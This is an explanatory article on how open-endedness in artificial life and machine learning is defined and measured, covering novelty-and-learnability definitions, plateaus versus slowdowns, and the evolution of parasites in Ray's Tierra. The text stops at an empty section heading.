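# Measuring open-endedness, and why open-ended systems reach plateaus of complexity

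## What open-endedness means and how a plateau is recognised

Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. The term comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers study living processes by imitating them in software, hardware or chemistry. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the term. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organism for more than three and a half billion years and shows no sign of stopping. Since about 1990, researchers have written many programs in the hope of achieving something similar, but most produced a burst of novelty and then slowed or stalled.

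Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that "end" has two meanings, so a process can be open-ended because it never stops or because it has no set goal. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A ball dropped through a board of pins can land anywhere but stops within seconds, while a system caught in a loop runs forever and reaches nothing new. Biological evolution has neither a stopping point nor a goal. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) concede in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that the word "interesting" in the definition is vague and subjective, and they list finding a better one as an open problem.

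### Where the idea came from

The two systems that look open-ended are the biosphere, with perhaps a trillion species of microbe alone, and human culture, with its languages, legal systems, mathematics and art. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that open-endedness separates human culture from the cultures of other animals, which also accumulate changes. For example, leafcutter queens carry fungus from their mother's colony to their own, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has diverged genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs also spread between groups and grow more complex. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan holds that such animal traditions run into constraints and halt, whereas human culture "never has to stop". His claim about human culture is an extrapolation,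 since the human record is very short compared with the biological one.

Attempts to reproduce such a process by machine date from the first computers. In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones, and designed a self-reproducing machine inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update their state by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. His design showed that complexity could increase, but it left open what would drive the increase, as *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) observes. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments between 1953 and 1956, in von Neumann's group at Princeton. Patterns in his one-dimensional automaton copied themselves, exchanged material and became parasites on one another. Barricelli hoped for what he called "unlimited evolution", but *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb,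 2015) recounts that for the next thirty years most researchers used evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. A workshop in 1987 revived the older ambition.

According to the history in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024), the phrase "open-ended evolution" appears in work by Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996. In 1991, Ray had also described Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs. The programs evolved complex and varied forms early on, but then produced no further significant innovations. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, says the research field arose from this failure and similar ones elsewhere.

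Researchers still do not agree on a definition. Participants in a 2015 workshop in York concluded that more than one kind of open-ended evolution is worth studying, and that researchers should distinguish the visible signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might produce it (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution*). By 2019 many had shortened "open-ended evolution" to "open-endedness", because processes without Darwinian evolution also seemed to qualify. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal definition based on what an observer can predict and learn. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, still found no coherent definition in the literature and offered another.

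### Evolution in software

Darwin's argument applies to any collection of things that vary, pass on their characteristics and differ in how successfully they reproduce. A programmer can meet these conditions in a few lines of code. The program holds a population of, say, a thousand candidates, each with a string of symbols as its genome. It copies them with occasional random changes (variation), and the copies resemble their parents (inheritance). Some candidates leave more copies than others (selection), so their characteristics spread.

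Evolving programs differ most in how selection works. In a conventional evolutionary algorithm, the programmer writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, for instance by how far a simulated robot walks. Many artificial-life worlds have no such formula. Their organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest become common. This matters because a fitness function that sits outside the system cannot itself evolve. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) says that an evolutionary algorithm usually runs for perhaps a couple of days, then converges on a solution or gets stuck.

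### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning the thing that changes is the behaviour of an individual agent. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard arrangement. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it uses its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to pick one; the environment responds with a new observation; and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The goal is a policy π that makes the expected total of those numbers as large as possible:

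V(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T],

where R_t is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything left to chance. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the expected total rises.

A fixed environment limits what an agent can learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person alone with a 19-by-19 grid and a supply of black stones, who tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player using white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have played for millennia.

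*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The agent's opponent is therefore never hopelessly strong or weak, and each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learning system generates it without a human teacher.

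An autocurriculum may cycle through the same strategies without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock gives the opponent a reason to play paper. The best reply is then scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. Complex games can have a milder version of this problem. An agent that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones, so old strategies start to work again. Designers of successful self-play systems therefore keep many varied past policies as opponents.

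### Novelty, diversity, complexity and adaptation

Discussions of open-endedness conflate novelty, diversity, adaptation and complexity. An artifact here is anything a system produces that an observer can inspect, such as an organism, a policy or a proof. Novelty, in the everyday sense, means that an artifact has not appeared before. Diversity is the variety of artifacts that exist at one time. Adaptation is change that improves survival, reproduction or reward. Complexity is the hardest to define. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* bases it on the information in an organism's description that affects what the organism does, so random filler does not add to it.

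An example from the York workshop shows that novelty and adaptation can continue with no rise in diversity and little in complexity. In a world of strings of 0s and 1s, longer strings leave more offspring, and mutation sometimes adds a digit. The population starts at a length of about 10 and later reaches 1,000. Each record length is new and is an adaptation, and new records can continue until memory runs out. Diversity need not rise, because longer strings displace shorter ones and the population stays bunched near the current record. Complexity barely rises either, because only length affects a string's success, and writing the number 1,000 takes ten binary digits, compared with four for the number 10.

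The opposite case, in which popular measures keep growing but the behaviour seems unimpressive, is more awkward. Arend Hintze built a model in which each agent walks across a grid by following a genome made of the instructions left, right and forward, and scores more for crossing squares that few others have crossed. The compressed size of the genomes, a common stand-in for complexity, grew exponentially, and so did the differences between separate runs. Hintze found the behaviour underwhelming and concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity. Taylor blames the model, in which each instruction has one fixed meaning and the world has almost no physics, so evolution can only find more walks.

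Evolution can be open-ended without producing ever more complex organisms. Bacteria, for example, have stayed simple for billions of years and have kept evolving new forms. Banzhaf and colleagues read the literature as treating continual novelty as necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and continual growth of complexity as sufficient but not necessary.

### What people mean by a stall

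Researchers speak of stasis, stalling or running out of steam in at least three different situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a system repeats itself. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that any finite, deterministic system closed to outside influence must eventually return to an earlier state, after which its history recurs exactly. A row of w cells, each 0 or 1, has 2^w possible states, so it cannot run for more than 2^w steps without a repeat. That limit is 1,024 steps for ten cells, but for 300 cells it is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the theorem by itself explains few observed stalls. In practice, repetition comes much sooner, from dynamics like those of rock-paper-scissors, in which the same challenges recur even though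 the details may differ each time.

In other cases the chosen measure saturates while the system keeps changing. An agent's win rate against a fixed opponent cannot rise above 100 per cent, however much its play continues to develop. A subtler form of the problem is that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of thing they have specified in advance. At York, David Ackley gave the example of the major transitions in evolution, in which separate organisms combine into a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, as single cells did in becoming animals. A count of single cells would miss such a transition. *TerraLingua* (2026) criticises most definitions of open-endedness on similar grounds, because they fix the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody foresaw. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in their *Editorial Introduction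 to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, accept that researchers need to follow up general-purpose measures with ones made for the particular system.

Progress can also continue but become slower and require more resources. In Geb, Alastair Channon's artificial world of evolving neural-network creatures, the complexity of the most complex individual rises with the logarithm of the world's size and of the maximum brain size when he increases both together. Each doubling of both adds the same amount of complexity. This relationship has no ceiling, but ten more such gains would require a world and a maximum brain size about a thousand times larger.

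A plateau is a lasting flattening of a stated measure while the system keeps running. If progress slows but its rate stays above zero, it is a slowdown, and many reported plateaus may be slowdowns that researchers stopped observing too soon.

### What a finite run can show

A run can show a plateau over the period observed, for example if no new kind of organism appears after the first hundred thousand of a million generations. But even if new kinds keep appearing until the end of the run, the system may still plateau later. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend limited claims, such as that a measure rose without bound up to a certain generation.

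Curve-fitting helps a little, because statistical methods can show whether a bounded or an unbounded curve fits the data better. The bounded function t/(t + b) flattens towards 1 as time t grows, while the unbounded function t^a, with a between 0 and 1, rises ever more slowly but eventually passes any given number. In Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, an unbounded curve best describes the growth of fitness. This is good evidence about the years of the experiment and weaker evidence about later years.

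A plateau may not be permanent either, unless the system has provably used up its possibilities. One of Lenski's populations produced a bacterium so different that it amounted to a new species. Some of those at York thought it sensible to start by assuming that artificial worlds are unbounded and just need more time and space. Others thought the worlds lacked some essential ingredient, in which case extra computing power would only prolong the wait. Ackley proposed a test that bears on this dispute. When a measure hits a ceiling, the experimenter raises the physical limits, such as memory or population size, and checks whether the ceiling moves.

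### Generality and strategic competence

For learning agents, the dispute is more specifically about whether more computing power or a richer world makes them ever more general and strategic. Stanley and colleagues suggested in 2017 that open-endedness might be a path to artificial intelligence, reasoning that it had produced human intelligence. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites stronger claims by Hughes and colleagues, that open-endedness is essential to artificial superintelligence, and by Genewein and colleagues, that a suitable open-ended search yields progressively stronger general performance. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, says that agents trained on a finite stock of challenges hit a "learning wall" when the challenges run out, while agents from open-ended training cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

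Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including held-out tasks, which are test tasks that the designers kept out of training. Held-out tasks are essential because an agent can do well on a thousand familiar tasks by learning each one separately.

Strategic competence is skill at planning ahead and at anticipating and countering what other agents do. Other improvements are easy to mistake for it. A simulated wrestler that wins more often may have learned to anticipate its opponent's moves, or it may just have better balance. Leibo and colleagues distinguish choosing a strategy, such as whether to cooperate, from the skill of carrying it out through a sequence of elementary movements.

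An agent can be strategic without being general, and vice versa. A program that plays superb Go and nothing else is strategic but narrow, while a robot that can walk over unfamiliar terrain has some generality but no opponent to outwit. An open-ended system needs neither property. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, bred new pictures from existing ones and built up an archive that kept branching into new regions, such as insects and faces. The system contained no artificial agent that could become general or strategic. Zhu and Van Roy point out that even an agent that endlessly generates novel and learnable policies does not necessarily acquire information that improves its performance.

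## A definition from novelty and learnability

A system is open-ended to a given observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), because they wanted a single definition to cover biological evolution, human technology and learning programs. The definition formalizes a remark by the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros that people who watch an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

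Suppose a system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer has a statistical model, X̂_t, that can predict any later artifact X_T. A loss function, ℓ(t, T), compares the prediction with the real artifact and is larger when the prediction is worse. For example, ℓ(10, 50) is the observer's error in predicting the fiftieth artifact after seeing ten. Because chance may affect what the system produces, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which an experimenter could estimate by running many identical copies of the system and averaging their losses.

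### The two conditions

The first condition is novelty:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, every future artifact is eventually followed by a less predictable one. More predictable artifacts can come in between, as long as a later one is eventually harder to predict than all those before it. Hughes and colleagues compare this with "potential surprise", which the economist George Shackle published in 1949. It is the surprise a person would feel at an event if they still saw the world as they do now when it happened.

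The second condition is learnability:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's history grows. An observer who has seen twenty artifacts must predict the fiftieth better than one who has seen ten, and seeing a twenty-first must improve the prediction again.

One example of such a system is a research laboratory, with its papers as the artifacts and a student at another laboratory as the observer. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and contemporary particle physics harder still, so the sequence is novel. Reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict, so the sequence is also learnable.

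This definition replaces the word "interesting", which made earlier definitions vague, with a loss function that determines which features of an artifact count. The student probably ignores a paper's font and studies the method, so an unexpected font adds nothing to the loss. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's artifacts, invent a more interesting sequence and credit the system with it.

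### Why each condition is needed

Few people would call a television showing random static open-ended, even though every picture is new. Static fails on novelty because an observer can learn its statistics, and more watching cannot reduce the randomness that remains. A television that someone keeps switching to new channels, each with its own arbitrary statistics, fails on learnability. Every switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one.

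The formal condition for novelty is stricter than this account of the televisions suggests. It requires that later outputs be harder to predict than earlier ones for an observer who has stopped learning. Every future frame of static is equally hard for that observer to predict, so the first television fails from the start, not only once the observer has learned its statistics. The second fails on novelty too if the channels are all drawn at random in the same way, since a channel a thousand switches away is no harder to predict than one two switches away.

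Hughes and colleagues also imagine three observers of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find each design novel but cannot grasp the principles behind it. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs novel and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands every design and is surprised by none. The system is open-ended only for the student.

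### A system with four things to learn

A small example shows how a plateau appears in these terms. Suppose that a system has K things to teach. The first artifact uses one of them, the second uses two, and so on until an artifact uses all K, as does every artifact after that. An observer learns one new thing from each artifact until none are left. If the loss is the number of things in artifact T that the observer has not yet learned, then

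ℓ(t, T) = min(T, K) − min(t, K),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With K = 4 the losses are as follows.

| Artifacts seen (t) | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

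Novelty requires every entry in a row to have a larger one somewhere to its right. This holds up to the third artifact but fails at the fourth, because no later artifact is harder. Learnability requires the numbers in each column to fall at every step down. They do so until the column for the sixth artifact, which ends with two zeros. The observer had learned all four things after four artifacts, so the fifth did not help. From then on, every loss is zero and both conditions fail. If there were no limit on the number of things to learn, the loss would be T − t and both conditions would hold forever.

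Real systems and observers do not last forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define a finite version. A system is open-ended with horizon τ if the conditions hold for all t and T below τ. They put the horizon at about a month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a huge set of generated tasks. In the table, the horizon is 4 because both conditions hold when t and T are at most 3, but novelty fails once the fourth artifact is included.

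This works only if the harder artifact T′ may lie beyond the horizon. In the table, the artifact harder than the third is the fourth, which is beyond the horizon. If T′ also had to come before τ, no system could qualify, because any finite list of losses has a largest entry. To establish a horizon, an experimenter therefore has to observe the system beyond it.

The definition excludes plateaus, but it allows slowdowns of any severity. For example, a system with loss ℓ(t, T) = 1/t − 1/T is open-ended on any horizon, because the loss always rises with T when t is fixed and always falls with t when T is fixed. But once an observer has seen a hundred artifacts, its loss on any later artifact stays below 0.01. For practical purposes such a system has stopped, and the definition does not distinguish it from one whose surprises keep growing without slowing.

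### How much depends on the observer

Whether a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended depends on the observer. One observer always predicts that any future number will equal the last one seen. After seeing t numbers, it predicts that the T-th number will be t, so its error is T − t. This is the same loss as for the system with unlimited things to learn, so for this observer the counter is always open-ended. Its predictions improve with a longer history only because the last number seen is closer to the one it has to predict. Another observer has learned the rule and predicts every number exactly. Its loss is always zero, so both conditions fail. For an observer that starts with the first method and later works out the rule, the counter is open-ended only until then.

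A trivial system can therefore meet the formal conditions if the observer is poor enough at predicting. Hughes and colleagues accept that the choice of observer is a free parameter, and they treat humans as the most important class of observer because the purpose of AI research is to produce things of value to people. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, where a reasonable observer could be one whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction. This method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Such an observer would rule out the counter, whose program is very short. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and an ideal predictor of this kind would eventually predict almost perfectly any simulation that runs without outside input or true randomness. Many artificial worlds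 are such simulations, so they can look open-ended only to observers with limited computing power.

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned largely by playing against themselves. Each version of the program during training counts as an artifact. An oracle that already knows the perfect strategy could predict how often each version will win against it. No version would surprise the oracle, so AlphaZero is not open-ended to it. An average human player finds the program's play novel earlier in training than an expert does, but at some point can no longer learn anything from it. Hughes and colleagues say a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers.

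The observer's memory also limits how long a system stays open-ended. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. At first the sequence is open-ended for the reader, because the articles keep getting harder to predict and knowledge of one subject helps with others. Once the reader's memory is full, they forget old articles as they read new ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many articles they have already read. The sequence then stops being learnable for them, even though there are still articles left to read. An artificial observer with a larger memory might find the same sequence open-ended for much longer than a human would.

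An open-ended system can also produce an endless series of novel and learnable artifacts while leaving large gaps in its coverage of a domain. For example, researchers have found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### A weaker form, and one based on compression

Learnability in its strict form is very demanding. If a single paper from the laboratory leaves the student no better at predicting just one later paper, the whole sequence fails. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history may occasionally fail to help:

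P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ.

If δ is 0.05, the chance that the extra artifacts bring no improvement must be below 5 per cent. They suggest relaxing novelty in a similar way, and leave open whether δ should be a constant or vary with t, t′ and T. The weaker version allows an occasional useless artifact, but the system with four things to learn still fails it, because once the observer has learned all four, the probability that extra artifacts bring no improvement is 1.

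They also restate the definition in terms of compression. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a good code gives short descriptions to outcomes that the observer expects. An outcome with a probability of one half takes about one bit to record, and an outcome with a probability of one eighth takes about three. Write |C_t(X_T)| for the number of bits that an observer who has seen t artifacts needs in order to record artifact X_T. The conditions become:

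- novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that |C_t(X_T′)| > |C_t(X_T)|;
- learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, |C_t′(X_T)| < |C_t(X_T)|.

The descriptions keep getting longer if the observer's knowledge is frozen. An observer who keeps learning finds more patterns to exploit, so the description of any given artifact gets shorter. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

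The code may also lose some detail, provided that the reconstructed artifact is close enough to the original. A system might count as open-ended at one level of allowed error but not at another, so an experimenter could plot the number of bits needed against the error allowed. Open-endedness in the broad sense then requires the whole curve to rise for later artifacts and to fall as the observer's history grows. There are several ways to make this precise, such as comparing the curves at every level of error or only on average.

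### Definitions that ask for less, or for more

An earlier definition does not require learnability. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later generate something that the observer considers new. They wanted to isolate one elementary property, because earlier authors had tied open-ended learning to several others, such as autonomy, curiosity and the ability to form abstractions. An open-ended process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things, though the gaps between them can be arbitrarily long.

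The paper notes that some trivial problems meet its definition. Examples are an agent given the goal of counting to N, for ever larger N, and a robot that has to travel at a series of speeds ever closer to its maximum. The paper suggests excluding such cases either by having a more demanding observer, who accepts only what is "substantially new", or by requiring new kinds of goal as well as new goals. A robot might then move on from target speeds to target positions and then to arrangements of objects. The paper acknowledges that even this can produce trivial variety. An observer who counts every unfamiliar picture as new would also call television static open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' stricter condition for novelty excludes static, because static does not become harder to predict.

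Sigaud and colleagues also propose a test, which is to count the new goals that an agent discovers or masters over its life and extrapolate the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total grows in proportion to time, or even to the logarithm of time, but not if it approaches a constant. Logarithmic growth slows severely. An agent that masters ten new goals between its first day and its tenth needs until the hundredth day to master ten more, and until the thousandth for the next ten.

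Zhu and Van Roy set a higher standard based on useful information, which is the information an agent needs to earn more reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that lets an agent choose actions that earn that much on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time, so logarithmic growth is not enough.

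They work this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Three bits are enough to identify the best of eight machines, so the useful information can never exceed three bits. An infinite row of machines with independent payoffs is not open-ended either. The gambler can always try another machine and may find a better one, but the useful information grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tries.

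Their example of an open-ended environment has an infinite row of switches. Turning on a switch adds a fixed, hidden amount to the reward. The amounts average −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six is worth turning on, and an agent that turns on switches at random loses reward on average. Each good switch the agent identifies raises its reward, and there are always more to find. An agent that considers only the first hundred switches stops gaining useful information at a hundred bits, whereas one that gradually considers more switches can keep gaining it at a steady rate. The theory does not yet extend to environments that change in response to the agent, which include nearly all the systems researchers have built.

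The three definitions therefore differ on whether a process that slows down is still open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues accept any process that keeps producing something new, and Hughes and colleagues accept any sequence whose difficulty keeps rising, however slightly. Zhu and Van Roy require new information to arrive at a steady rate and to be useful. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it has no link to better performance.

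### Whether open-endedness can be measured at all

In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) object to trying to measure open-endedness at all. Any measure relies on some model of what the system does. A truly open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and then the measure no longer captures the system's behavior. The search for suitable measures is therefore itself open-ended, and they conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

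The objection fits the three levels of novelty that Banzhaf and colleagues distinguished, as summarised in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. Variation is a new instance of something the model already describes. Innovation requires a change to the model, such as a new type of thing or a new relationship. Transformation requires new concepts for building models. A measure fixed in advance works well for variation, but on this account an open-ended system has to keep producing innovations and transformations.

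To support their case, Stepney and Hickinbotham analysed eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry. The runs were meant to test whether spreading the population over a surface protects it from parasites. It did, and the arms race with the parasites also produced a range of unexpected behaviour. The researchers began with general-purpose measures and, according to Channon and colleagues, relied mainly on one that separates evolutionary activity driven by selection from neutral drift. They then had to devise new measures for particular innovations they had found. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees with them, arguing that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so.

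Hughes and colleagues reply that choosing an observer removes the difficulty. Even if there is no objective answer to whether a system is open-ended, there is one to whether it is open-ended for a particular observer, and researchers can study that question with theorems and experiments. If the observers are human, an experimenter can measure how well humans predict the system.

This answers the complaint that the concept is subjective, and it partly answers the other complaint. When a system moves outside the observer's model, the observer's predictions get worse, and the definition counts that as novelty. But the loss function stays fixed, and it determines which features count. If an observer judges aircraft by the shape of their wings, the loss will plateau when the wings stop changing shape, even if the engines keep improving. A loss that covers every detail of the artifact would avoid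 this mistake, but it would also count details that nobody cares about, such as the font of a paper. Stepney and Hickinbotham's advice to follow general measures with specific ones still applies to the choice of a loss.

### Attempts to apply the definition

Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people to judge how novel and learnable the artifacts are, asking a language model to do so, or training a predictive model on the artifacts as they appear. The last method is closest to the formal definition. The experimenter saves copies of the predictive model at different stages, tests each copy on later artifacts and fills in a table like the one above. For a hundred artifacts, the table has 4,950 entries with t of at least 1, and each entry needs an average over repeated runs. Human observers are harder to use because the experimenter can't save copies of a person at different stages of learning,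 and would instead need separate groups of people who had seen different numbers of artifacts.

A complete table, like any record of a finite run, can neither confirm novelty or learnability on an infinite horizon nor refute novelty there. But statistical error aside, one pair of histories in which the longer one gives no better predictions is enough to refute strict learnability.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use the definition or measure something close to it. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the training process satisfies both conditions. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but places many current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. The original definition allows for degrees only in the length of the horizon.

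*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) describes a program that generates images and a second program, the appraiser, that acts as the observer. The generator's reward equals the drop in the appraiser's loss as the appraiser learns. An image the appraiser has already learned earns little because the loss starts low, and pure noise earns little because the loss hardly falls. The reward measures learnability for a chosen observer. It does not test the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which also requires the surprise to keep growing over a sequence of artifacts.

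*TerraLingua* studies a simulated society of language-model agents that write texts and leave them for one another. One of its four measures of complexity is surprisal, which is higher when a language model finds a text less probable. With a fixed language model, this resembles the loss of an observer whose knowledge is frozen, so it can indicate novelty but not learnability. Two experimental conditions had higher rates of novelty than the condition with the most complex texts, but their average complexity was 0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.73. The paper attributes the extra novelty to noisier writing, because the agents in those conditions built less on earlier texts. It concludes that novelty is evidence of open-endedness only when artifacts also persist, build on one another and grow more complex.

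None of these amounts to a standard test. Soros and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed quantitative measure of open-endedness.

### The argument about superhuman intelligence

Hughes and colleagues wanted a formal definition chiefly to support their claim that artificial superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention. By artificial superhuman intelligence, they mean a system that can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Human individuals and societies gain new knowledge and technology by open-ended invention, so they argue that a system that surpasses humans across such a range must be able to do the same.

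The argument depends on counting invention among the tasks. A system could in principle outperform every human at a long list of fixed tasks, such as diagnosing diseases or translating novels, and then never produce anything new, because "a level no human can match" is a finite standard. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about an automated process whose goal is to build an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Once the process succeeds, it need not produce any further novelty.

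Learnability causes a different problem. If a superhuman system's discoveries became too hard for people to follow, the system would stop being open-ended for human observers, however intelligent it was. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and they consider such a system unsafe because people could no longer make informed decisions when overseeing it. Their argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that open-endedness for human observers is essential to a superhuman intelligence that people can still understand and direct.

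They also argue that a data set collected in advance is unlikely to teach a system to invent efficiently, because invention requires continual adaptation to what has already been produced, and people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions came about. For related reasons, they deny that models trained on fixed data are open-ended. To build an open-ended system, they recommend something closer to the scientific method, in which the system forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results.

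Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, not that it is sufficient. During training, AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, the experts improved by studying them, and it then found others that beat the improved experts. It was therefore open-ended for humans by this definition, yet it could only play Go. Hughes and colleagues add that the rules of the game made the search manageable, and that people could appreciate the results largely because people had invented the game. Self-play of this kind cannot by itself make discoveries that combine ideas from distant fields. They propose using foundation models, large models trained on very varied data, to provide breadth and steer an open-ended search towards things that matter to people.

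## Tierra and Avida: self-copying programs

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, an artificial world with no fitness function, at the University of Delaware. Its organisms are short machine-code programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes the aim as a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared suddenly. He skipped the origin of life by writing the first organism himself, and later organisms evolved from it.

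### How a program lives in Tierra

Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a virtual computer whose code tolerates mutation better. Its language has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. In most machine languages, a jump gives the exact address of its destination, so inserting a single instruction can make many addresses wrong. In Tierra, a short pattern of 0s and 1s follows each jump, and the processor moves to the nearest place with the complementary pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110.

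The programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. A run starts with one ancestor of 80 instructions. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size. It then reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. When the copy is finished, it receives its own processor, and the parent starts making another copy. The ancestor takes about 800 steps to make each copy.

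The operating system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Once the soup is 80 per cent full, the system deletes programs, mostly the oldest, although a program that makes errors moves up the queue for deletion. Bits in the soup occasionally flip at random, and copying introduces further errors. The instructions are also slightly unreliable, so one meant to add 1 occasionally adds 2.

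### Parasites and shrinking genomes

If every program gets an equal slice of time, a shorter program finishes copying itself sooner. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

A program can become shorter by losing its copying code and using a neighbour's. Programs can write only to their own memory, but they can read and run code anywhere. Flipping one particular bit in the ancestor turns the pattern that marks its copying code into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much. Its offspring have no copying code, but they can find the pattern that marks it in a program a few hundred instructions away. The offspring's processor then runs the neighbour's code and produces another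 parasite. The host's own processor keeps running as before, so the parasites harm the host only by adding competition.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. When they became too common, hosts grew scarce, many parasites found no copying code within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite's processor ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the address and size stored in the processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out. The remaining programs were closely related, and among them evolved a 61-instruction type that could reproduce only next to others like itself. Later, 27-instruction cheats invaded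 by seizing processors that were passing between neighbours.

Ray had designed none of these relationships. They helped maintain diversity. In one experiment, he switched off mutation and started with 20 sizes of host, and eight remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

### Longer runs

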